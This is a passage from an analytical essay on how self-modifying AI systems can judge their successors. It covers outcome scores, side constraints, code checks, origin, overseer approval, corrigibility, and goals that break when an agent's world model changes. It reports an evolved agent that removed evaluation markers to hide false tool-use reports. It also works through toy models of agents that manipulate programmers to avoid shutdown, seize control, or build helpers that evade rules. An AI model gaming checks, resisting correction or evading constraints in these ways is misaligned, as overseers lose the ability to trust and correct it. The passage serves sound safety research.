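The clade score offers a practical answer to the asteroid problem. It estimates how successful the best agent produced by further search from a given starting point will be. The machine doesn't have to describe that agent, because it learns from experience how productive each line of descent tends to be. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the estimated quantity exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

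However, the proof addresses a much easier version of the Gödel machine's problem. It assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that every test can be repeated under the same conditions, and that proofs take no time or computation. Schmidhuber's machine has one life, and every step of its search uses up some of it. An agent that will only ever meet one asteroid can't learn from earlier asteroids how often further search succeeds. It could use experience with other problems, but it would then have to judge how similar those problems were.

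### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents but not the procedure that a parent agent follows to look for improvements. The designers wrote that procedure for programming tasks and assumed that an agent that gets better at the tasks will get better at modifying itself. This is plausible when both are programming, but getting better at writing poetry would not usually make an agent better at rewriting its code.

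Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that produces new versions, and the second part can rewrite itself. They tested the system on programming, on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

The system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine on programming. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks from the other two areas:

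| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modification procedure | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The improvement on paper decisions looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. The differences between hyperagents and the hand-adapted machine were also not statistically significant. The researchers did show that the system could find for itself roughly what people had previously supplied by hand.

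The changes to the modification procedure included a lasting memory and a way to track performance. To test whether such changes helped on other tasks, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them build agents for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure made essentially no progress in 50 rounds, while the evolved ones made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that writes modifications rather than the part that performs tasks.

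The researchers kept the language model, the tasks and the evaluation method fixed in these experiments, and in the main ones they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. They don't claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves the evidence an agent uses to decide what to change. The agent can compare its failures on two tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another line of descent. Suppose two failures each have four possible causes, and only one cause is on both lists. If the failures have a common cause, the agent knows which part to repair, whereas from either failure alone it would have had to guess among four. The method raised a fairly small language model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the program around the model. The same program reached 96.9% with a different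 model.

### When aiming at the goal makes it harder to reach

These archives draw heavily on open-ended search, a field where researchers question whether a search should aim at its goal at all. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that an ambitious goal is often a bad guide because the steps that lead to it don't resemble it. The people who worked on vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and someone funding only devices that looked like progress towards a computer would probably have passed over vacuum tubes.

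In their best-known experiment, an evolutionary algorithm bred controllers for simulated robots in mazes. One version bred from the robots that finished nearest the exit, and its robots tended to collect in dead ends close to the exit. Another version, called novelty search, ignored the exit and bred from robots that finished where few others had. On the harder of two mazes, the first version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

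The maze suited novelty search because it had a limited number of places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering away, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Most spaces of programs are more like the open maze. Writing 1,000,000 and 7 in the scratch registers would be novel, as would writing millions of other pairs that don't help find 2 and 6.

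The robot experiment in *Hyperagents* gives a similar result in a system that modifies itself. In the test task, the agent had to write a reward function that would train the robot to raise its torso as high as possible. A standard function that rewarded torso height, the obvious choice, scored 0.348. Training with such a reward can leave the robot standing tall, even though jumping would raise its torso higher. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that led the robot to jump, and their median score was 0.372.

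These results are good evidence against using the goal as the only guide to which intermediate steps to keep, but the goal is still needed to judge success. Lehman and Stanley still ended a run when a robot reached the exit, and the researchers judged the jumping robot by the height of its torso. Likewise, the agent needs a search that tolerates 3 and 5 in the scratch registers along the way, but it should still write only 2 and 6 in the real ones.

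For self-modification, this separation depends on a safe place to try the intermediate steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in isolated environments with time limits, and nobody used the weaker ones for real work. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its tools while working on a task. An agent that modifies itself in use can tolerate fewer temporary failures, because an intermediate version may already be doing something that matters.

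### Scores in place of goals

All the coding systems rely on outcomes to some extent. The Huxley and Mendel machines both define an agent's utility as its average success rate on test tasks, regardless of how its code is written. The Darwin Gödel Machine has one requirement about the program itself, that a child must still be able to edit code, but the obvious reason for it is that such a child can produce further improvements.

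These systems specify a measured proxy for what people want. Nobody wants a solved benchmark task for its own sake, and a program that passes the tests may still be insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain. Zhang and colleagues describe benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient, and warn that a self-improving system could amplify any gap between the benchmark and what people want.

The researchers found such a gap in a side experiment on hallucination, which here meant that an agent claimed to have used a tool, for example to run its tests, when it hadn't. The scoring program detected false reports using special markers in the logs. One evolved agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, without fixing the false reporting. The researchers could trace the change because the archive recorded every modification.

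The agent changed something the scoring program relied on but left its goal and the scoring program alone, much like the edited predictor that left a protected goal file intact. Keeping the evaluation fixed, as *Hyperagents* does, prevents a system from raising its score by rewriting the test, but not by changing something the test relies on.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review evidence that when language models revise their own answers without outside feedback, they stop improving after a few rounds and often get worse. They conclude that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on benchmarks and criteria that people supply.

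In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It divides the process into periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. An evaluator that improves could close gaps like the one with the markers. But suppose an agent scores 60% under the old evaluator and its successor scores 80% under the new one. The successor may be better, or the new evaluator may give higher scores for the same work. Testing both agents with both evaluators would help, but if the evaluators disagreed, somebody would still have to decide which one to trust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a paradox: the more open-ended a self-improving system becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it keeps improving.

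## Judging changes by rules, structure, origin or approval

Premise 5 claims that standards based on features other than outcomes either fail or come down to outcomes. Rules about acts, facts about code, the history of a change and somebody's permission are harder cases for this premise than test scores because, unlike test scores, they are not results of any kind.

### Rules that successors also have to obey

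Many people think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a side constraint, because it limits how an agent may pursue its goals without being a goal itself. In the register problem, "never write a pair you haven't checked" would be a side constraint on an agent that wants the $20.

Obeying this rule differs from wanting few unchecked writes. Suppose two faulty machines are each about to write an unchecked pair, and the agent can stop both only by writing one unchecked pair itself. An agent that wants as few unchecked writes as possible will write the pair, while an agent that obeys the rule will refuse. So the rule isn't equivalent to an outcome standard, at least not one that anybody would hold for the sake of the registers.

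Because the rule says "you", it applies only to the agent, which could build a helper that writes pairs without checking them and never break the rule itself. People treat some of their own rules this way, and someone who refuses to gut a fish may still buy fillets. A goal about the registers avoids this problem because wrong numbers count against it equally whether the agent or a helper put them there.

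The gap matters more for an agent that can rewrite itself. If modification counts as replacement, the rewritten agent is also a successor. A constraint on "my own acts", read narrowly, then gives the agent no reason to keep that constraint in its next version. If checking the constraint takes computing time, the agent has a reason to remove it.

The obvious repair is to add "and never build anything that breaks this rule, including this part of it". A successor that obeys the longer rule will build only successors that obey it, so the rule tiles. To apply it, the parent has to establish something about every act of a successor S:

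∀o ∀b (Takes(S, o, b) → Permitted(b))

This is the statement a parent proves under an outcome standard, except that "Permitted" replaces "Good". The parent still has to predict what kinds of act the helper will take, but not their consequences. That can be easy, as it was for the helper whose only writing instruction runs after the checks.

Other rules are much harder to apply this way. "Never build a deceiver" requires predicting effects, because whether a sentence deceives someone depends partly on what that person will believe after hearing it. "Never build anything that harms people" is almost entirely about effects.

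The rule also has to specify how sure the parent must be that a successor will follow it. Almost any successor has some chance of breaking the rule, so a parent that accepts no risk will build almost nothing. If it accepts a 0.1% risk each time and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one rule-breaker in 1,000 generations is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A designer could instead limit the risk for the whole chain, but would probably choose that limit by comparing the harm a rule-breaker could do with the good the successors could do. The agent would still be following a rule, even though the designer had used outcomes to write it.

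### What a checker can read in the code

A standard based on the program's structure can avoid forecasts. If the program is written in a suitably restricted language, a checker can confirm line by line that no instruction opens a network connection. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the check concerns the code itself, not its behavior. A weak agent can therefore run the check on a much smarter successor and always get an answer.

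The check has to cover any code the successor might load later, because otherwise it could fetch the forbidden instruction from a file. If the check covers that code and shows that no part of a system can open a connection, the combined system can't open one either.

But the helper without a network connection can still write 3 and 5. A structural standard allows anything that the permitted instructions can do. A designer can strengthen it by requiring a proof with every modification, as Amin proposes, which might show that each write follows a correct check. This stronger requirement is more useful because it is closer to a statement about the registers, but it is also harder to prove.

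A defender of structure can reply that every standard, including an outcome standard, needs a fixed part. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whatever does the modifying has to stay unmodified at least during the change. The Gödel machine keeps the background for its proofs fixed, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks fixed.

Perrier describes this with three operations on a system's state: U updates the system, D distinguishes kinds of system, and R is the system's representation of itself. For two operations, [U, D] means UD − DU, the difference that their order makes. If [U, D] is zero, applying the test D before or after the update gives the same result. For example, suppose a system recognises its own kind by testing whether a program multiplies correctly. An update that only makes the program faster does not change the test's result.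 An update that breaks the multiplication and changes the test to "adds correctly" produces a program that passes the new test but would have failed the old one.

Perrier proves that the trouble spreads. If R is built from D and from parts that the update doesn't disturb, then

[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how R is put together. Unless the terms happen to cancel, an update that disturbs the test also disturbs any self-description that relies on it. A system that can rewrite its own test of identity therefore can't count on the test to show that it is still the same system.

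The argument shows that something must stay fixed during each change, but a defender of structure needs to show that the same thing must stay fixed every time. Version 1 can use its evaluator to approve version 2's evaluator, and version 2 can then replace the code that version 1 kept fixed. A system could eventually replace every part of itself this way, as long as some other part stays fixed during each change.

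To preserve continuity over a long series of modifications, a rule could require each version to resemble the one before. Suppose each version must keep 90% of the previous version's lines, and each update replaces a random 10%. After 22 updates, less than a tenth of the original program is left, even though every version met the requirement. Comparing each version with the first one instead would prevent this, but then no successor could ever differ from the original by more than 10%.

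Resemblance is harder to interpret in trained networks. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can change nearly every number in the parameter file without changing any output. Changing a few well-chosen numbers can alter the outputs greatly. A small but nonzero difference between two files is therefore weak evidence that the networks behave alike.

### Where a change came from

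A realistic agent protects the goal it has, including any mistakes in it. If a programmer mistypes the goal file so that it specifies a product of 15 instead of 12, the agent will write 3 and 5, and it will oppose anyone who tries to correct the file. Asking how the number got into the file would expose the mistake, but a rule about acts or a test of continuity might not.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposes an AI that asks this about its whole design. Yudkowsky introduces "causal validity semantics", under which the AI regards its goals and code as the product of a chain of causes that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to their intentions. He calls a cause that enters the chain from outside the plan "extraneous". In his example, an AI is typing "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r". The AI deletes it unless it has a specific reason to think that "frqendly" is better.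 It treats a bug or a flipped bit in its own goal system the same way.

The principle behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". An AI that follows it would change the 15 back to 12, because the 15 came from a slip rather than the programmer's intention. It could also accept much deeper corrections, including the removal of the standard itself, which few standards for self-modification authorise. If the programmers decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and rewrite itself without it.

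Yudkowsky also applies the principle to an AI that begins to suspect its programmers are fundamentally wrong about its purpose. More assurances from them won't help, since they come from the people it suspects. But the same people gave the AI its goals and reasoning, so if their thinking is worthless, those are too, and it has no better source to turn to. The AI therefore has a reason to work with the programmers to find the mistake instead of acting alone.

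Yudkowsky admits that the principle is probably flawed, because it never reaches a first valid cause. The programmers' values came from their upbringing and from evolution, and before life began there were presumably no valid causes at all. Applied without limit, the principle invalidates everything, including itself. His answer is "renormalization", in which the system as a whole judges each of its parts and its own history. An arbitrary addition should then stand out because the rest of the system doesn't support it. This seems a reasonable description of how people revise their views, but it is less reassuring as a guarantee, since a system whose errors support one another could pass its own review.

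A good origin doesn't guarantee a good change either. Careful, well-meaning programmers sometimes make programs worse, and evolutionary search produces useful programs from random edits. When somebody can check the result, the origin may not matter at all. For example, people could verify Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without knowing how Fable found it.

How far this standard avoids outcomes depends on what counts as a sound origin. Ordinary software can apply it without considering outcomes at all. As Perrier points out, source control, deployment pipelines and cryptographic attestation establish from outside whether a program is the same one as before. A device that installs only updates with a valid signature does not need to evaluate what they do, but it will therefore install a signed update containing the 15. Yudkowsky's AI can catch the slip only because it compares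 the number with what the programmer meant to achieve. Its standard therefore refers to outcomes indirectly, through the programmers' intentions.

The idea had little direct influence on the later mathematics. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI is for. In their 2013 work on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff judged self-modifications by their consequences. Yudkowsky has also warned readers that everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier is obsolete. The idea survived only as the wish for an AI that accepts that it may have been built wrong and helps people correct it.

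### Leaving the decision to someone else

An agent can also defer to an overseer's judgement. Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the action they expect the overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.

An approval-directed agent judges each action by the rating it predicts the overseer would give that action, and doesn't try to obtain high ratings. Suppose it could bribe the overseer to rate all its later actions as excellent. An agent that wanted high ratings would offer the bribe, but an approval-directed agent would predict how the overseer would rate the bribe itself, which is presumably very badly.

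The design answers Premise 3 of the argument for outcomes fairly well. That premise concerns standards that approve particular changes in advance, but an overseer can judge each change when it comes up, so nobody has to list the acceptable ones beforehand. Mistakes may also do less damage than they would in an agent with the wrong goal, which has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. An agent with an inattentive overseer may simply do mediocre work until somebody notices.

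In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that evaluating acts is much less demanding for people than evaluating whole futures. To judge an AI's act well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one containing a diamond. The overseer might be able to work out which one by reflecting for long enough, but can guide the AI by knowing only as much about the boxes as it does.

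Even that is demanding when the AI knows a lot. Suppose an approval-directed chess program finds that sacrificing its queen wins the game. An overseer who looks only at the board may rate the move as a blunder, and the program will then play a weaker move. The overseer also has to see and understand the program's analysis.

A proposal to build a successor is harder for an overseer to judge, because the AI doesn't know what the successor will do either and so can't tell the overseer. The overseer can read the design, look at the successor's record, or limit what it can do, but the AI could have done all of these itself. A human overseer therefore has no special way around Vingean uncertainty. There are still good reasons to ask for approval, since the overseer may have better values than the AI and may make different mistakes.

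The overseer also needs some basis for the ratings. Suppose it rates the best available act 1 and every other act 0. An agent that is 90% sure of its pair expects a rating of 0.9 for writing it and 0.1 for leaving the registers alone, so it writes the pair. On average this loses 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 20, or $82. To prevent this loss, the ratings have to reflect how much worse a wrong pair is than an empty register. The overseer therefore has to know the payoffs, even if the agent doesn't.

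An overseer could instead rate acts by rules, and approve any helper that checks its pairs. The agent's standard would then have the same strengths and weaknesses as the rules. It would also be as stable as the rules, since an approval-directed agent stays approval-directed only as long as the overseer would approve of its doing so.

Yudkowsky objects that the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the overseer's judgements. As Christiano reports it in a comment on Arbital, a system that predicts human approval might infer, for example, that people approve of acts that maximise expected utility, for some notion of utility that isn't quite theirs. In unfamiliar situations it might then do something disastrous while predicting that people would approve. An agent that consults its overseer about unusual acts would catch some of these errors, if it recognises which acts are unusual.

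Human supervision is also slow. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change can check 48 in an eight-hour day, while a program that makes one change per second makes 86,400 in a full day. The reviewer could delegate most of the work to AI assistants, but would first have to approve the assistants.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes accepting some of this delay. It calls for laws that require outside testing and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposal could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. A waiting period doesn't require agreement about what a successor is for, but whoever tests the model during that time still has to decide what counts as failing.

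### An agent that lets people correct it

Approval is useful only if people can withdraw it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

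The last condition means that a corrigible agent may build only corrigible agents. This sets a standard for successors without specifying what they should achieve.

Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, since an agent usually achieves less once it is switched off. Soares and colleagues study this in a small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function rewards achieving the ordinary goal if they don't press the button and shutting down if they do.

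The size of the payment matters. Suppose the agent will earn $20 if it keeps running, and the chance that the programmers press the button is 50%. For $1, it can talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%. For another $1, it can behave alarmingly instead, which raises the chance to 90%. Its expected earnings are then:

| Payment for shutting down | Do neither | Talk them out of it | Alarm them |
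|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00 | $17.10 | $1.90 |
| $20 | $20.00 | $19.10 | $19.90 |
| $100 | $60.00 | $27.10 | $91.90 |

With no payment, the agent manipulates the programmers into leaving it on, and with $100, it frightens them into switching it off. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can manipulate the programmers in either way at some cost, a low enough payment makes the first kind of manipulation worthwhile and a high enough payment makes the second worthwhile. In this example, only payments between $17.75 and $20.25 avoid both problems, and the range would narrow around $20 if manipulation cost less.

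Paying the agent exactly what it could otherwise earn makes it indifferent to the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a larger aim: an AI that *wants* to keep the switch and its effect intact even when it can modify itself. Indifference alone doesn't achieve that. In the model, the agent shuts down through its own last act, so if it has already built a helper, it can shut down as asked while the helper carries on. And if giving the helper a working button costs $1, the agent has a reason to leave the button out. A constraint on "my own acts" has the same gap, because it doesn't cover what the helper does.

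Soares and colleagues also reject penalizing the agent for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without a button. The agent would still have an incentive to prevent the correction, so it would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a system that never searches for such methods, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

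In the 2026 workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that one design does so in a version of the off-switch game. In each round, the assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person's decision, or turn itself off. The assistant's utility function adds five separately weighted terms: deferring to the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and performing the task.

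The weights must fall steeply enough that the lower terms combined can never outweigh deference. Suppose they are 10 for deference, 8 for keeping the switch usable, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding side effects and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting at once scores −1, so acting at once lowers the total by 20 points. The other terms could raise it by at most 19 points, with 12 from truthfulness and 2 from the task, which both range from −1 to +1, and 5 from avoiding side effects. Disabling the switch can't improve the score for keeping it usable, so the assistant waits, however attractive the task.

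Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents. If the assistant has learned the terms slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation in a round grows at most in proportion to the error. One part of the side-effects term can penalise any change to the five terms or their weights, though Nayebi expects designers to hard-code both in practice.

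The guarantee covers agents with this design. If an attacker alters the agent, no procedure can decide in every case whether the altered version will *ever* stop being corrigible. Nayebi shows that an auditor can efficiently check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps, which would suit an approver willing to repeat the audit before each audited period ends.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can be corrigible and do harm on average, or do good on average and resist correction. To show that this design is beneficial, Nayebi has to assume that the person is vigilant, meaning they switch the assistant off whenever they expect its act to turn out worse than doing nothing. In the register problem, a corrigible assistant would ask before writing 3 and 5, but it would write them if its owner couldn't multiply and said yes. The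 agent in this design can do without an outcome standard only because the vigilant person has one and can predict results well enough to use it.

### Keeping something true all along

The usual outcome standard concerns an end state, such as the registers holding the right pair or the road reaching the city. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that an AI could instead want the world to keep a certain property continuously. In his example, an AI that wants a person to end up with power might lock them somewhere safe, gather power for itself, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to keep power throughout can't follow this plan, because it takes their power away at the start.

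A preference like this survives self-modification without an extra clause about successors, because it concerns a property of the world rather than of the agent's own acts. If a helper would take away the person's power, the agent has the same reason not to build the helper as it has not to take the power away itself.

Whether an AI designed to preserve people's ability to correct it would seize control depends on how its goal is defined. Suppose people can currently correct an AI, but each year there is a 5% chance that they permanently lose this ability. If the AI does nothing, people can expect to have the ability for about 19 of the next 100 years. If it seizes control for one year and uses the time to make the ability permanent, they can expect to have it for 99. An AI that maximizes the number of such years therefore seizes control. An AI that values only whether the ability lasts *without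 interruption* gives that plan a score of zero and leaves people in charge, but if the ability lapses by accident, this AI has no reason to help restore it. A workable version would probably have to value restoration while refusing to cause the interruption, and that refusal looks very much like a side constraint.

Byrnes offered the suggestion as a toy example and contrasted it with caring only about the distant future. It is still an outcome specification in the sense used here, because it ranks histories of the world by something people could value apart from any rule. But it shows that an outcome standard need not aim at a final state, and that some of the fear of such standards is a fear of distant goals that would justify any means.

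### Whether a standard survives reflection

All of these standards have to remain in place once the AI can reconsider them. Current language models mostly get their standards from training that isn't designed for reflective stability. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this will become a problem as models improve.

They picture a model's plans as a stack. "Be helpful and honest" might be at the top, with "solve this equation" under it and "try factoring" at the bottom. To do long tasks well, a model has to abandon plans that aren't working, which means going back up the stack and choosing again. An ideal planner would do this whenever rethinking some level would change what it does next. But a planner that applies this test to every level will also apply it to the top one. If the model would drop honesty on examining it,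 getting better at planning could lead it to do so.

Lucassen and colleagues looked for the two ingredients separately. To study how models abandon plans, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly and told them to begin by factoring. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch to the quadratic formula, and compared the answers with when the models actually switched. A second experiment had four models choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A third used preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, to measure how strongly reflection pushes a model towards changing its preferences. Larger and more capable models showed more of both ingredients.

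The study points to a worrying trend but does not show the failure itself. Giving up on factoring is very different from giving up on honesty, and the models tested are now several generations old. In more recent experiments, self-modifying systems lost safeguards in a different way. The agent that removed the markers for detecting false reports and the system that passed on an instruction to skip certificate checks were both under pressure to score well. Neither result establishes that a model would discard its standards just by thinking about them.

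### Which standards come down to outcomes

One can test whether a standard reduces to outcomes by looking for a case where following it leads to a result that the people who chose it consider worse. If the standard still forbids the better result, it does not reduce to outcomes.

| Standard | What the agent has to know about a successor | Does it come down to outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraint | What kinds of act it will take | No, unless the rule is about effects, as in "never harm anyone" |
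| Code invariant or continuity | What its program contains | No |
| Origin | How it came about | A signature doesn't, but "what the programmers intended" usually does |
| Approval | What the overseer would say about it | Only if the overseer judges by outcomes |
| A property that the world keeps | Whether the property would last | Yes |

Premise 5 is therefore too strong. An agent could have a coherent policy of never installing a successor that opens network connections, however much good the successor would do. Its designers probably chose the rule for its effects, but they could have had another reason. For example, someone may think it wrong to build a machine that deceives people, whatever the consequences.

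The premise is right about choosing between permitted changes. The rule about checking, like the split criterion for proof-based agents, gives no reason to prefer a helper that finds the pair in a second to one that never writes anything. A signature and a code invariant have the same limitation. An overseer can rank the two helpers only by caring about something beyond the rule, most obviously whether the right pair ends up in the registers.

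## When the outcomes themselves cannot be specified in advance

The payoffs for the two registers cover every pair of numbers that anyone could write, but goals about the wider world rarely cover every possible outcome. Somebody has to describe the outcomes using the concepts available at the time, and a successor may learn things that those concepts don't cover. The argument for an outcome standard began with the claim that an agent can't list its successor's acts. If the agent can't list the outcomes either, the same argument may count against an outcome standard too.

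### A goal in the terms of an old theory

An agent predicts results with a model of the world, also called an ontology, and its utility function may assign values to the states of that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old function may not apply to anything in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it no longer has a way to score a state of the room.

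An agent that cared only about its sensor readings would avoid the problem, because a new model doesn't change which readings are possible. De Blanc rejects this solution because such a goal is only a proxy for the changes people want.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. Let U be the utility function over the old states, and let φ be a function that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

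In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the mapping a computer search found. The last column adds a second goal, in which the four old cells were worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 from left to right.

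| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility, original goal | Utility, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 30 |

The program searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. To test a pair, it translates a cell from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a step in that model, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It also checks that the two models predict the same observations.

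The best pair from ten runs is still quite rough. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, the new model predicts cell 4 with certainty. Going through the old model gives cell 4 only a 36% chance and cell 5 about 50%. The original goal survives because the right end looks different from every other cell in both models.

Goals about things the agent can't observe are harder to translate. Suppose two states of the old model differ only in whether a stranger in another city is in pain, and this never affects anything the agent sees or does. Swapping the two states changes no prediction, so the search could easily match them the wrong way round. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it mainly to start discussion of the problem.

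Later work looks for concepts that carry over from one model to another. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment using different internal concepts, and proves conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. The paper cites the fact that language works as evidence that people's concepts largely converge. But the result assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and the agent in the corridor changed its model because the new one made different predictions. A goal may also depend on a concept that doesn't meet the conditions.

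Even a simple translation can leave a choice open. Suppose the agent learns that the machine stores three copies of each register, and that the copies can disagree. "The number in the register" could now mean the number in most of the copies or the number in all of them. The two readings agree whenever the copies match, so the agent's past experience doesn't settle which one its owner meant. If changing two copies takes less effort than changing three, the agent has a reason to prefer the first reading.

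### Results nobody has thought of

An agent may also leave possibilities out of its model. Early industrialists never judged how likely global warming was, because it hadn't occurred to them. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* calls this limited awareness. A person's awareness can grow by expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones, or by refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones.

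It would help if an agent knew in advance how such a discovery should change its beliefs. One proposed rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

where E and F are any two events the agent was already aware of, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery.

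Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. Suppose this person thinks an affair is twice as likely as an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. The rule would keep the ratio at two to one, but a party would explain the visit, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

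An agent can still prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. It can add an extra possibility, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for an agent that suspects its model is incomplete:

value of act a = ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value according to the model)

Here ξ(a) is the chance that act a leads to something unforeseeable, and v\* is the value the agent assigns to that.

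Suppose the agent with the registers expects $18 from installing a new routine if the result is one it can foresee, and $0 from leaving its code alone. It gives the routine a 1% chance of an unforeseeable result, which it values at v\*. If v\* is −$1,000, installing is worth 0.99 × 18 − 0.01 × 1,000, or $7.82. If v\* is −$2,000, installing is worth −$2.18, so the agent should decline.

The answer therefore depends on v\*, which the agent has little basis for choosing. If it can only place v\* between −$3,000 and $500, installing could be worth anything from −$12.18 to $22.82, and the formula can't determine whether to install.

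But the agent can compare two routines that carry the same unforeseeable risk. If one is worth $18 on the foreseeable results and the other $17, the first is better by 99 cents whatever v\* is. Steele and Stefánsson similarly argue that someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would ruin every investment equally. So an agent may be able to rank similar rewrites even if it is unsure whether to rewrite itself at all.

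Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about estimating v\*. In their example, a policy-maker is considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The policy-maker might favour the plan in every case they can describe and still reject it, because the unforeseen effects of past technologies were mostly bad. That is reasonable, but it requires relevant experience. A long series of small, harmless edits gives an agent little evidence about its first much more capable successor.

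They also defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which resembles Eisenstat's condition on an agent's future beliefs but applies to someone who expects to change only by becoming more aware. For example, a person who gives "some other weather" a 20% chance should expect, on average, to give it 20% after finding out what it is. Otherwise, the person is ignoring the judgement of someone just like them who knows about more possibilities.

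Before an agent can use this principle to defer to its more aware successor, it needs grounds for thinking that the rewrite adds awareness without damaging anything else. The principle excludes mind-altering drugs and other experiences that disrupt a person's reasoning, and a rewrite of the agent's reasoning may be more like taking such a drug than like simply becoming more aware. The successor will also have to decide how good or bad each newly discovered possibility is, but Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given.

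### Wrong goals that approve of themselves

A goal can be complete and clearly defined but still wrong, as with the mistyped goal file that specifies a product of 15. An agent whose file correctly specifies 12 has the same reasons to preserve its goal as the agent with the mistyped file. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any property where agents with different versions of it each want to keep their own.

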